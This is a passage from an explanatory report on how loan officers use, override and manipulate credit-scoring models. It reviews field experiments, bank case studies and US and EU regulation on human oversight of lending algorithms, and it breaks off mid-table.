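*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports field experiments at an Asian microloan company that varied whether loan evaluators saw limited or rich information about an applicant, and whether they saw the reasons for the algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, and the size of the benefit varied across the four combinations.

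How often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm mattered, but more disagreement wasn't always better. Contradictions within the algorithm's output helped them disagree at the right time. For example, a model might recommend rejecting the bakery while listing steady sales and prompt rent payments among its main reasons. An officer who sees only a 12% probability of default can't notice such a contradiction.

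In Arizona State University's interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that showing the reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm but made their overrides more selective. Suppose, for example, that a model is right about 90 of 100 applicants and an officer overrules it on ten. If the officer picks them at random, on average one override corrects a mistake and nine create new ones, so accuracy falls to 82%. If six of the ten correct a mistake, accuracy rises to 92%.

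When both kinds of error cost the same, overrides help if more than half of them are right. With the bakery's payoffs, the share that must be right depends on whether the officer is overriding a rejection or an approval. Approving firms that the model would reject pays only if more than 12 in 13 of them repay. Rejecting firms that it would approve pays if more than 1 in 13 of them would have defaulted.

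Lu also said the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals, but the interview doesn't cover how the researchers knew which rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Reasons need enough facts to check them against

A two-stage experiment with a large Asian microloan company suggests that showing people the machine's explanations isn't enough on its own to improve decisions. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that people didn't improve on the machine's decisions when they had only its explanations or only a large amount of information about the applicant. When they had both, their involvement significantly reduced defaults compared with the machine alone.

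*Better together* (2025), a W. P. Carey School of Business news article about the research, gives the default rates. The limited file held 12 facts, such as income and payment history. The rich file added about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and how often the applicant visited places such as cinemas and hospitals.

| Who made the decision | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company's process before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
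| People with the rich file | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the rich file | 5.2% |
| People with the rich file, the AI's recommendation and its reasons | 3.1% |

With the bakery's payoffs, cutting the default rate from 5.2% to 3.1% would raise expected profit from 1.62 to 2.99 per 100 lent. That is about $3,400 on a loan of $250,000, which would easily pay for an officer's time, but less than $7 on a loan of $500. The article gives no sample sizes. A default rate can also fall because evaluators approve fewer people, so one would need the number of loans the company made to know whether it earned more.

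Lu and Zhang argue that the combination of reasons and facts made evaluators think again. Evaluators linked the facts the AI highlighted to others they had overlooked, and sometimes saw why the AI was wrong. For instance, the AI treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they play more. When evaluators reconsidered its recommendations, the gap between men and women shrank.

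Differences in the information provided may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that loan specialists did better when they saw less. The specialists had a short form and a score with no reasons, so they had little basis for telling a mistaken score from a correct one. Evaluators with a full file and the reasons for the machine's output could check those reasons. They could also see which facts the output already reflected, which should reduce double counting. Neither set of experiments compared reasons with a simple two-way message, so it is unclear which would help a bank more.

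Officers may also choose not to look at the explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these appeared purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics, which suggests that participants preferred not to know whether the AI penalised these groups.

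In a second experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. So if a bank shows explanations only when officers click a button, few may click it, particularly if their pay depends on whether loans are repaid.

### Prediction sets hide the choice of cut-off

Prediction sets, which list the possible outcomes for a borrower, are another way to show more than a single score. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the value of these sets to decision-makers is unclear. Someone with a calibrated probability can work out how to act once they know the cost of each mistake. A set doesn't show which of its outcomes is more likely, so the person has to invent a rule for using it.

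One rule is to plan for the worst outcome in the set, and Hullman and colleagues cite research showing that sets are ideal for doing this. In lending, the rule means approving applicants whose set is "repay" and rejecting those whose set is "repay or default". In the earlier example, 95% coverage gave the set "repay" to every applicant with a PD of up to 30%, so an officer following the rule would lend to a firm with a PD of 25%, on which the bank should expect to lose 11.25 per 100 lent. With 99% coverage, only applicants with a PD below 5% got "repay", so the officer would reject the bakery at 6% and give up an expected gain of 1.10.

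Whoever picks the coverage level therefore implicitly sets the cut-off. The bank could pick the level that makes the set change at a PD of exactly 7.7%, but it would have to work out that cut-off first, and the officer would get the same two-way message with a more complicated label.

The stated coverage of a prediction set is also easy to mistake for a claim about the individual applicant. Hullman and colleagues note that even published research sometimes calls these sets "personalised". They see more promise in tasks with many possible outcomes. A doctor looking at a photograph of a rash may forget a rare disease, and a short list of conditions can be a useful reminder. A loan officer already knows that the borrower may or may not repay, so listing both outcomes doesn't help in the same way.

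Hullman and colleagues also warn against judging a display by how many decisions turn out right, because luck affects outcomes and some mistakes cost more than others. This matters little in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, where both kinds of mistake cost the same and luck mostly evens out over thousands of decisions. It would matter much more at a bank, where an officer can be right about most approvals and still lose money.

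### Models that sometimes give no advice

A lender can also withhold the model's output for some applications, which researchers call abstention. This resembles the referral band that some lenders already use, except that the officer gets no score for those applications.

Confident people may be more willing to accept an AI's advice if the AI sometimes withholds it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 members of the public make eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. One group got advice from an AI every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and then had it withhold advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people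 switched to the option the AI recommended.

| Participants' view of their own financial skills | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of the sample | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The rise among self-described experts differs clearly from the fall among everyone else, though that fall on its own was small enough to be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own opinion, and that making a few decisions without advice gives them a break. Loan officers, who handle many similar files, might react the same way.

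But accepting more advice didn't necessarily improve participants' decisions. Each problem had two good answers, and when participants had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other, so they gained nothing by switching. An exploratory analysis suggests that self-described experts also accepted more of the advice that would have improved their decisions. Participants didn't have to be financial professionals, and they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

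Withholding a recommendation could also help officers who fear blame. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a theoretical model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which people face an extra penalty when they go against a recommendation and are wrong. In that model, withholding the recommendation on uncertain cases can improve decisions.

In the earlier example, fear of blame led the officer with a $77 bonus to follow the model's mistakes, rejecting a firm with a true risk of 4% and approving one with a true risk of 12%. If the model gives no recommendation and any default costs the officer $1,000, approving the first firm brings an expected gain of $37 and approving the second an expected loss of $43, so the officer correctly approves the first and rejects the second.

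This works only because the officer knows the true risks. In the experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues chose at random when the AI would abstain, whereas a credit model would probably abstain on the applicants who were hardest for it to predict. Jansen and colleagues found that human underwriters did worst relative to the machine on such loans. A lender that withholds the score there may overrate its officers' judgement on the loans where they most need help.

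## Whether tighter control of overrides works or moves the problem to the inputs

A lender that distrusts its officers' overrides can limit or forbid them. People who think officers should follow the model expect this to remove most of the harm, but those who blame pay and career incentives expect an officer with a sales target to find another way to get the loan approved. The easiest way may be to change the model's inputs, since the officer who wants the loan approved often enters the applicant's income and debts.

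### A bank that allowed no overrides

In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied nearly 250,000 consumer loan applications at a major European bank that used only hard information. An earlier version, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), describes the process. The officer entered the applicant's data, and the software returned a rating from 1 (safest) to 24 (riskiest). The software rejected anyone rated worse than the cut-off, and the officer could not override it. But the officer could change an entry and ask for a new rating, which the researchers call a scoring trial.

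Officers earned a fee for every loan, and their bonus, which could reach 25% of their salary, did not depend on whether borrowers repaid. The fee was slightly higher for applicants with better ratings, but getting a rejected applicant approved was worth about 20 times as much to the officer as improving a rating by one notch. Officers therefore had a strong reason to change the figures of applicants who had narrowly failed, and much less reason to change anyone else's.

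The bank checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans after making them. Its official records kept only the last trial for each application. Officers generally didn't know that one little-used risk system archived every trial, and this archive made the study possible.

In one case from May 2009, which took 13 minutes, a customer with debts of €23,000 asked for a loan of €4,000 and received a rating of 12, one notch too risky to pass. The loan officer raised the customer's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, which did not change the rating, then cut the debts to €10,000, which improved it to 11. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, but the rating went back to 12, so the officer re-entered €10,000 and booked the loan. The official records showed a customer with debts of €10,000 who had passed.

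### What happened when the cut-off moved

Repeated trials don't prove manipulation, because officers also make typing mistakes and correct them. A change in the bank's cut-off helps to distinguish manipulation from corrections. On 1 January 2009, management tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 (lower ratings are better) because it was worried about the economy, but left the officers' sales targets unchanged.

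| Applicant's first rating | Average trials in 2008 (cut-off 14) | Average trials in 2009–10 (cut-off 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

In 2008, the number of trials jumped between ratings 14 and 15. After the cutoff changed, it jumped between 11 and 12. Officers had no reason to make more typing mistakes on applicants rated 12 because the bank had started rejecting them. Officers ran trials less often for applicants rated 15, presumably because these applicants were now too far from the cutoff to be worth the effort.

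About one in six applications that failed on the first trial had passed by the last. The improvement came from the part of the rating based on income, costs, assets and debts, which officers could easily change. The parts based on the credit bureau's score and the customer's account history hardly changed.

### Why extra trials predict default

Berg and colleagues found that loans that had needed many trials defaulted more often than other loans with the same final rating, and that the difference was concentrated at the cut-off. If officers had been correcting honest mistakes, the final rating would have been more accurate than the first, and these loans would have defaulted no more often than the others.

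| Loans that only just passed | Default within 12 months, one or two trials | Default within 12 months, three or more trials |
|---|---|---|
| Rating 14, in 2008 | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Rating 11, in 2009–10 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

The first rating helped predict default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not, so the new figures seem to have added no information. Defaults were also more common when officers spent less time on each trial and when they lowered the customer's recorded debts or costs. Officers have to document any income they add, but they can leave out a debt without paperwork.

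The manipulation was widespread, and low-performing officers did more of it towards the end of the year. Berg and colleagues estimate that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

An officer who knows something good about a borrower might also falsify a figure if the bank allows no honest override. The default rates suggest that this was not the usual motive. But overrides were banned throughout the period, so the study can't show whether the bank would have made better loans by allowing them. The study's strongest evidence concerns the tighter cut-off, which moved the manipulation to a new group of applicants.

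### How one false figure damages the model

Suppose a café has debts of $230,000, and the model would give it a PD of 12% based on that figure. The officer leaves out one large loan, so the file shows debts of $100,000 and the model returns a PD of 6%, which passes the 7.7% cut-off. With the usual payoffs, the bank expects to earn 1.10 per 100 lent, when it should expect to lose 2.80. The loan doesn't appear in the bank's report on overrides, because the model approved it.

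The damage grows when the bank uses its records to refit the model. Suppose it lends to 100 firms that really have low debts, of which 6% default, and to 50 firms like the café, of which 12% default. The bank's records show 150 firms with low debts and 12 defaults, a rate of 8%. The refitted model gives every such firm a PD of 8%, so the bank rejects them all, including the 100 that really have low debts and on which it was making money.

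Officers then have to understate the debts of honest firms too, or lose the business. Because the recorded debts are no longer accurate, a developer who sees only the final entries may wrongly conclude that debt has stopped predicting default.

A model can also stop working without any false entries. Agarwal and Ben-David found that this happened when officers began to make larger loans. If a model deteriorates, the bank therefore needs to check both how officers enter the data and what loans they make.

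### A second person with different incentives

A bank can leave the loan officer's pay alone and require someone with different incentives to approve risky loans. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) tested this on about 76,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank. Loan officers there were paid for volume, while risk managers received a fixed salary. The risk managers worked in one city, never spoke to borrowers, and decided from the documents and their exchanges with the loan officer. One rejected a couple's application to buy an old house because nobody had budgeted for repairs it clearly needed.

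The bank sent an application to a risk manager if the borrower's rating was poor enough or the loan was large enough relative to the home's value. In May 2009, it extended this rule to more loans. The table shows borrowers on either side of the new threshold whose loans were worth 90% to 100% of the home's value. A rating of 6 is riskier than a rating of 5.

| Borrower's rating | Default within two years: loans before May 2009 | Default within two years: loans from May 2009 |
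|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4% (no risk manager) | 4.4% (no risk manager) |
| 6 | 14.2% (no risk manager) | 2.5% (risk manager decided) |

Defaults fell for both groups as the economy improved, but once a risk manager had to approve the riskier group's loans, that group defaulted less often than the other. Comparisons of loans around the threshold and of changes over time both indicate that risk managers cut default rates by more than half.

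Officers could avoid the check by altering their entries, but here too the bank had recorded their original ones. If officers had done this to get their worst applications past the threshold, defaults would have risen among the unchecked loans, making the risk managers look more effective than they were. When Berg used the original entries to correct for this, the estimated effect shrank only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, although it was then significant only at the 10% level.

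The risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they saw. For rejections alone to have halved defaults, the rejected applicants would have had to be six times as likely to default as the accepted ones. Berg suggests that expecting a check also disciplines the loan officer. In the Catholic Church's traditional procedure for declaring saints, a "devil's advocate" argued against the candidate. Berg notes that candidates rarely failed, because knowing that someone would look for faults made their supporters behave properly. Similarly, a loan officer who expects hard questions may not submit the application for the crumbling house.

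This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The effect was no larger for inexperienced officers, which suggests that the risk managers were not simply making up for a lack of skill. It was also no larger for existing customers, so officers' loyalty to old clients doesn't seem to explain it. But the study had no data on which applications officers held back or prepared more carefully.

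Fewer defaults don't necessarily mean more profit, because the bank also lost good loans. Applications that went to a risk manager became loans about a third less often than others. Berg estimates that 15% of the lost loans would have defaulted within two years, but the paper's formula gives 10%. At the bank's expected recovery rate of about 69%, a 10% default rate would lose the bank about 3% of the amount lent over two years, against a margin of roughly 1% a year. The risk managers probably still helped the bank, but by less than the 15% estimate implies.

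### When officers write for the reviewer

Second signatures seem to work less well when the loan officer supplies opinions that the reviewer can't check. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, studied 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. All six used the same model, which combined financial data with the loan officer's answers to seven questions on matters such as management quality. The model produced a rating from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest), which the loan officer could override. For 77% of the ratings, a credit officer had to approve the result and could change it.

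Loan officers proposed higher ratings when a reviewer had to approve them. The difference averaged about 0.2 notches, equivalent to raising one rating in five by a full notch. Reviewers partly expected this and reversed about one override in six. But they seldom corrected inflated answers to the seven questions, which is where experienced loan officers exaggerated. For firms with strong accounts, where the answers counted most, nearly all the inflation came from the answers rather than overrides.

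These findings support the view that tighter control of overrides moves the problem to the inputs. A bank that counted only overrides would have missed most of the rating inflation at firms with strong accounts. Brown and colleagues also found that the reviews did not make the ratings more informative.

This evidence is weaker than Berg's because most banks reviewed either nearly all of their ratings or almost none, so the comparison between reviewed and unreviewed ratings may partly reflect other differences between banks. At the one bank with many ratings of both kinds, the effect was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for officers' experience.

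The studies also measured different outcomes. Berg measured defaults, while Brown and colleagues measured ratings, so the Swiss reviewers may have prevented some bad loans without improving the ratings. The type of loan probably matters too. A reviewer who has never met the borrower can question the income statement and valuation in a mortgage file, but has little basis for disputing an officer's claim that the baker's management is "above average".

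### Committees that expected a score

A model can also act as a check on people who are free to disagree with it. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomised trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small unsecured loans to small firms. A committee decided on each application. It included the officer who had visited the firm, the branch manager, and one or two credit specialists. When the members couldn't agree, they referred the case to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information, both of which were expensive for the bank.

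The bank had developed a score that predicted default from information already in the application file. For four months in eight branches, the researchers randomly assigned 1,421 applications to three groups:

- In the control group, the committee decided without a score, as usual.
- In the group with an immediate score, the committee saw it before discussing the application.
- In the group with a delayed score, the committee first made a provisional decision, knowing that the score would appear straight afterwards. It could then change its mind.

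Committees in the control group reached no decision on 11% of applications. Having a score, whether immediate or delayed, reduced this share by 4.6 percentage points, or about 40%. Committees with a score also spent about 16% longer per application, with the increase concentrated among those that took longest to discuss.

In the group with a delayed score, the share of undecided cases fell by 5.2 points. About three-quarters of that improvement (3.9 points) came before the committees saw the score, so the score's contents could not have caused it. The committees never reversed a provisional rejection after seeing the score.

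Paravisini and Schoar conclude that expecting a score gave members a reason to use what they already knew better. Nobody's pay depended on the score, and people outside the committee did not see the provisional decision. Members may have worked harder because their colleagues could soon compare their opinions with an independent number. They may also have felt safer making a decision that the score might support. The design can't separate these explanations. Asking the committee for a provisional decision may itself have encouraged it to reach one.

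Although committees made more decisions, defaults did not change significantly in the randomised comparison. When the researchers compared the eight branches with eight similar ones, defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower in the branches with scores, though this was significant only at the 10% level. The comparison between branches may still be the better guide, because by the third month committees were deciding as many applications without a score as with one, probably because they had learned to guess the score.

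At BancaMia, the officer still supplied the information behind the score, including impressions of how well the owner understood the business. The score predicted defaults about as well during the trial as before, so there is no sign that officers began to distort that information. But they had little reason to, because no cut-off or bonus depended on the score, whereas both did at the European bank. The two banks differed in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that officers are more likely to enter honest data when the score informs the lending decision than when it determines both the decision and their pay.

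### Written reasons

Many lenders make officers give each override a reason code, such as "new contract" or "strong collateral", so that the lender can compare how overrides with different codes perform. The code is useful only if someone can check it. The Swiss banks required a written report for each override, but accepted explanations as vague as "bank-specific reasons".

At the Chinese lender that gave officers the final say over its AI model, loans on which officers wrote long comments earned more relative to the model's terms. This only modestly supports asking officers for reasons, because those who know more about a borrower also have more to write. It doesn't show that making an uninformed officer write a paragraph improves the decision.

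A code that names a checkable fact also lets the bank verify the reason before it lends. If the officer says the bakery has a hospital contract, a colleague can ask to see it. Nobody can check "good character" that way, so a bank that accepts only checkable reasons will reject some genuine soft information as well as some excuses.

### Limits on the number of overrides

A bank may also set a maximum override rate, which limits both the damage a bad officer can do and the benefit from a good one. The table uses the earlier group of 100 firms with a PD of 8%, half of them safe (a 4% default rate) and half risky (12%). It shows the bank's expected profit from overrides by three officers, with and without a limit of 20.

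| Officer | Profit with no limit | Profit with a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks only safe firms | 120 | 48 |
| Picks only risky firms | −140 | −56 |
| Picks all the safe firms and 20 risky friends, and puts friends first | 64 | −56 |

The limit costs the bank 72 with the well-informed officer and saves it 84 with the badly informed one. If the bank employs only these two types, the limit saves money overall unless more than about 54% of its officers are well informed. The officer with friends earns the bank more from good overrides than it loses on the favours, as long as there is no limit. Under the limit, this officer uses all 20 overrides on friends and has none left for the safe firms.

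An officer who ranked firms by merit would do less harm under a limit on overrides, because only the best overrides would remain. But the limit gives officers no reason to rank firms this way. It may also encourage an officer who has used up the allowance to alter an applicant's debt figures, since a loan the model approves doesn't count as an override.

A bank could set a higher override limit for officers whose past overrides have turned out well. But few officers make enough overrides for the bank to tell skill from luck, so it would have to pool several years of results or judge whole teams. It could also require a second opinion on overrides beyond the limit instead of refusing them, so that an override with a strong case could still be approved.

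### Tracking overrides and inputs

The FDIC expects bank managers to review reports on how overrides perform. Losses on hometown loans were smaller under the Chinese lender's new evaluation rule, which suggests that these reports are more likely to change an officer's behaviour if the results affect that officer.

A bank that penalises officers only for bad overrides gives them a reason to disguise an override as an ordinary approval. It should therefore count defaults on all of an officer's loans and look closely at those that only just passed. The warning signs in the European bank's archive are three or more trials within minutes, debts that shrink between trials, and a cluster of approvals right at the cut-off.

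Counting trials will not catch every officer who manipulates the inputs. Berg and colleagues found that officers who had run many trials in the previous three months made loans that defaulted more often, even after allowing for the number of trials on each loan. They suggest that these officers had learned which figures to change and so needed fewer attempts. Officers who know the bank counts trials could also work out the changes on paper first.

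Officers have a harder time manipulating data they don't enter. At the European bank, officers ran fewer trials for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account records that officers couldn't edit. A lender can extend this protection by getting debt figures directly from a credit bureau, or by having someone without a sales target enter the data. For figures that officers still enter, it can keep every version and test whether the first or the last better predicts default. If the first does better, officers' changes are making the data worse.

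## Whether regulation pushes staff towards the model or away from it

Regulation shapes many of a bank's controls on overrides. US bank supervisors have mostly wanted banks to limit and track overrides, and anti-discrimination law makes each override a legal risk. European data-protection and AI law gives lenders reasons to show that people can overrule the model and sometimes do.

### What US supervisors have asked for

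National banks had official guidance on overriding credit scores for almost thirty years. The OCC, their regulator, told them in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) to set a maximum override rate, report overrides by reason, and track how the resulting loans performed. It accepted that overrides might rise while a bank moved from manual to automated lending, but it wanted banks to phase out any overrides they couldn't show to be effective.

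The OCC also objected to the common practice of leaving analysts' decisions on borderline applicants out of override figures. Suppose a bank sends everyone who scores between 190 and 210 to an analyst and doesn't count those decisions. If 400 applicants score below 190 and 100 score in that band, and staff approve 8 of the first group and 60 of the second, the bank would report a low-side override rate of 2% (8 out of 400). The OCC wanted banks to treat the top of the band as the cut-off, which gives 13.6% (68 out of 500). The second figure shows how much staff judgement the bank uses. But if the bank also caps its override rate, this method discourages staff from using judgement close to the cut-off, where a mistaken approval costs least.

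The 1997 guidance treated frequent overrides mainly as a threat to the scoring system. The OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve were more sympathetic to overrides in SR 11-7, their later guidance on all kinds of models. Banks still had to document overrides, evaluate the reasons and track the results, but the agencies took frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a likely sign that the model needed revision.

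SR 11-7 also warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. It recommended showing decision-makers a range of estimates instead of a single number. It accepted cautious adjustments to a model's output, but added that too much caution can lead users to discount the output. For example, if a bank adds two percentage points to every PD, officers who know this may subtract two or three points in their heads, and the bank loses control of its cut-off.

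In April 2026, the agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 and 2011 documents.

The agencies don't mention overrides in the new guidance's sections on model use, monitoring and governance. They still warn that even a sound and accurate model can be very risky if people misuse it, and they still recommend comparing its output with actual outcomes. A careful bank could conclude that it should track overrides, but the agencies no longer tell it to.

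### Ratings that also determine a bank's capital

Capital rules are stricter. Under the Basel Framework, an international standard for bank regulation, supervisors can let a bank use its own estimates of borrowers' probability of default (PD) to calculate how much capital it must hold to absorb losses. A lower PD usually means less capital. An override that lowers a borrower's PD can therefore help both the officer who wants to make the loan and the bank that wants to hold less capital, so supervisors have good reason to be suspicious of it.

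The Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook contains the Basel wording. A bank must identify who approves overrides and track the performance of overridden ratings separately. It must also monitor cases where staff excluded variables or altered inputs. That last requirement would cover the European loan officers who altered customers' debt figures to get a better rating, even though they never overrode a rating.

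The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation likewise covers changes to a model's inputs and outputs. Under Article 172, banks must also analyse the results of each person's overrides. This should reveal an officer who is consistently too generous, but only over a long period, because a reliable test needs about 300 overrides and few officers make that many.

In its 2017 guidelines on estimating default risk, the European Banking Authority told banks to set a maximum override rate for each model. It also told them to limit overrides that lower a risk estimate, but not those that raise it. This makes sense for protecting capital, but it may prevent a loan officer from acting on good news about a borrower.

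In the EU, Article 174 requires banks to combine statistical models with human judgement, which must take account of relevant information that the model leaves out. The Central Bank of the UAE is stricter about overriding models. Once a bank has approved a model, its staff must not ignore the output, even if the results are commercially disappointing. Risk managers must review a business team's overrides before they take effect.

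Capital rules mostly concern the rating, and an officer can approve or refuse a loan without changing the rating. But Article 144 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires ratings to play an essential role in credit approval, so a bank can't use one set of numbers to calculate its capital and another to decide whether to lend.

### Why an override can look like discrimination

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds in 1976. Lawyers distinguish between disparate treatment, which is treating similar applicants differently on one of these grounds, and disparate impact, which is using a neutral rule that hurts one group more than others without a good business reason.

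A lender that relies only on scores has a simple defence against a claim of disparate treatment. Two applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so it can treat them differently. The OCC explained in 1997 that overrides weaken this defence and told examiners to pay particular attention to them. An examiner could compare the low-scoring applicants whom officers had approved with applicants from another group with similar scores who had been turned down.

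Suppose that 100 white-owned firms and 100 Black-owned firms narrowly miss the cut-off, and officers approve 20 of the white-owned firms and 8 of the Black-owned ones. The officers may have had a sensible reason each time, such as a signed contract, and the 28 loans may make money. But the bank now has to show that the 20 white-owned firms were better qualified than the 92 Black-owned firms it refused. If the officers had followed the cut-off, the bank would have refused all 200 firms and would have no difference in approvals to explain.

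Overrides based on knowledge from relationships carry an especially high risk of favouring one group. If officers mostly know white business owners, most of the good news they hear will be about those owners. Their overrides can then favour white owners even when each override is honest and well informed.

Banning overrides doesn't stop staff from treating applicants unequally. The OCC listed two other ways they can do so while using a score: describing the facts subjectively before entering them, and helping one applicant to qualify but not another. An officer who re-enters a friend's figures until the application passes, but doesn't do this for a stranger, creates legal risk without overriding the score.

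The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate-impact liability from the regulation that implements the Act. The bureau argues that the Act's text has no wording about effects, and that earlier regulators had relied on congressional reports instead. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The firm considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

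In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Home lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. New Jersey also has its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are challenging (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

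If the federal rule survives, it might push lenders towards their models. Disparate impact was a major legal risk of using a model whose variables looked neutral, whereas overrides can still lead to claims of disparate treatment. But US authorities had also used disparate impact against lenders that allowed discretion. In 2013, the car lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million over a policy that let dealers mark up borrowers' interest rates. The rule therefore also reduces a legal risk of discretion, so its overall effect on the choice between models and officers is unclear.

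### Explaining a refusal

American lenders must also give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, although a business may have to ask for them. According to the CFPB's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender can't just say that the score was too low, but it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

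When a lender uses both a model and an officer, the reasons it gives for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. These are factors from the score if the score led to the refusal, or the factors that the officer reviewed if the applicant passed the score and the officer then said no. If the application fell into a referral band and an officer refused it, the reasons must come from both stages.

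An officer who makes a high-side override therefore has to give a reason that the bank is willing to put in writing, and a bad feeling about the applicant isn't enough. This duty discourages refusals based on intuition and at least creates a record of the reasons for high-side overrides. It doesn't discourage approvals based on intuition, because officers don't have to explain those to the applicant.

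### The European duty to let people overrule the model

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

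The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies. It would therefore cover a car loan to the baker, but not a loan to the bakery if the bakery is a company. The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed those for credit scoring to 2 December 2027.

Article 14 requires that people be able to overrule the model, but it doesn't require them to do so. An officer who considers every recommendation and agrees with all of them could meet the standard. But the article also requires the people overseeing the model to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and it doesn't warn them about relying on the model too little. The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment relied on it too little, and lenders could make that mistake worse if they train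 officers to watch only for automation bias.

### When a score counts as the decision

European data-protection law can also give lenders a reason to show that their officers sometimes disagree with a score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

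In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and got only a general explanation. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

The court disagreed and held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The EU court was also concerned that ruling otherwise would leave a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the bureau would have no duty to.

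The bureau's legal position therefore depends partly on what lenders' staff do with the score. It is hard to argue that the score didn't determine the outcome if lenders refuse 998 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores, and easier if officers approve 150 of them. The court set no threshold, so a lender or bureau that wants to stay outside Article 22 has a reason to build up a record of officers disagreeing with the score.

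A lender can produce such disagreements cheaply. With the payoffs used for the bakery, fifty loans of $25,000 to applicants with a PD of 8% would cost an expected $2,500 in total. The lender could have officers approve them almost at random and then cite fifty human decisions, although nobody had exercised any judgement.

European data-protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Notes of what the officer checked, and why, would be better evidence of meaningful review than the number of overrides, because a conscientious officer may agree with a good model nearly every time.

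An EU bank may therefore have to give ratings an essential role in approving loans, keep overrides below a maximum, and show that a person could have decided otherwise. These duties are compatible, since a rating can be essential without deciding every case. But an officer could easily take them to mean that they should disagree with the rating sometimes but not too often.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

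As a compromise, a lender might use the model when its predictions are fairly certain and leave the other cases to officers. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that this could amount to unlawful discrimination in the United Kingdom. Lenders often have less data on groups they served badly in the past, so the model's predictions for these groups may be more uncertain. If the lender withholds uncertain predictions from its officers, people in these groups are more likely to have to wait for a manual decision that depends on which officer they get. Two equally creditworthy people could face different procedures because the lender has more data on one person's group.

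Whether applicants are worse off also depends on how well officers decide the uncertain cases. In the table's invented example, the model's predictions are uncertain for 5% of creditworthy applicants from a well-documented group and 30% of those from a group with sparse data. The model wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants when its predictions are confident and 30% when they are uncertain.

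| Who decides the uncertain cases | Wrongly refused, well-documented group | Wrongly refused, group with sparse data |
|---|---|---|
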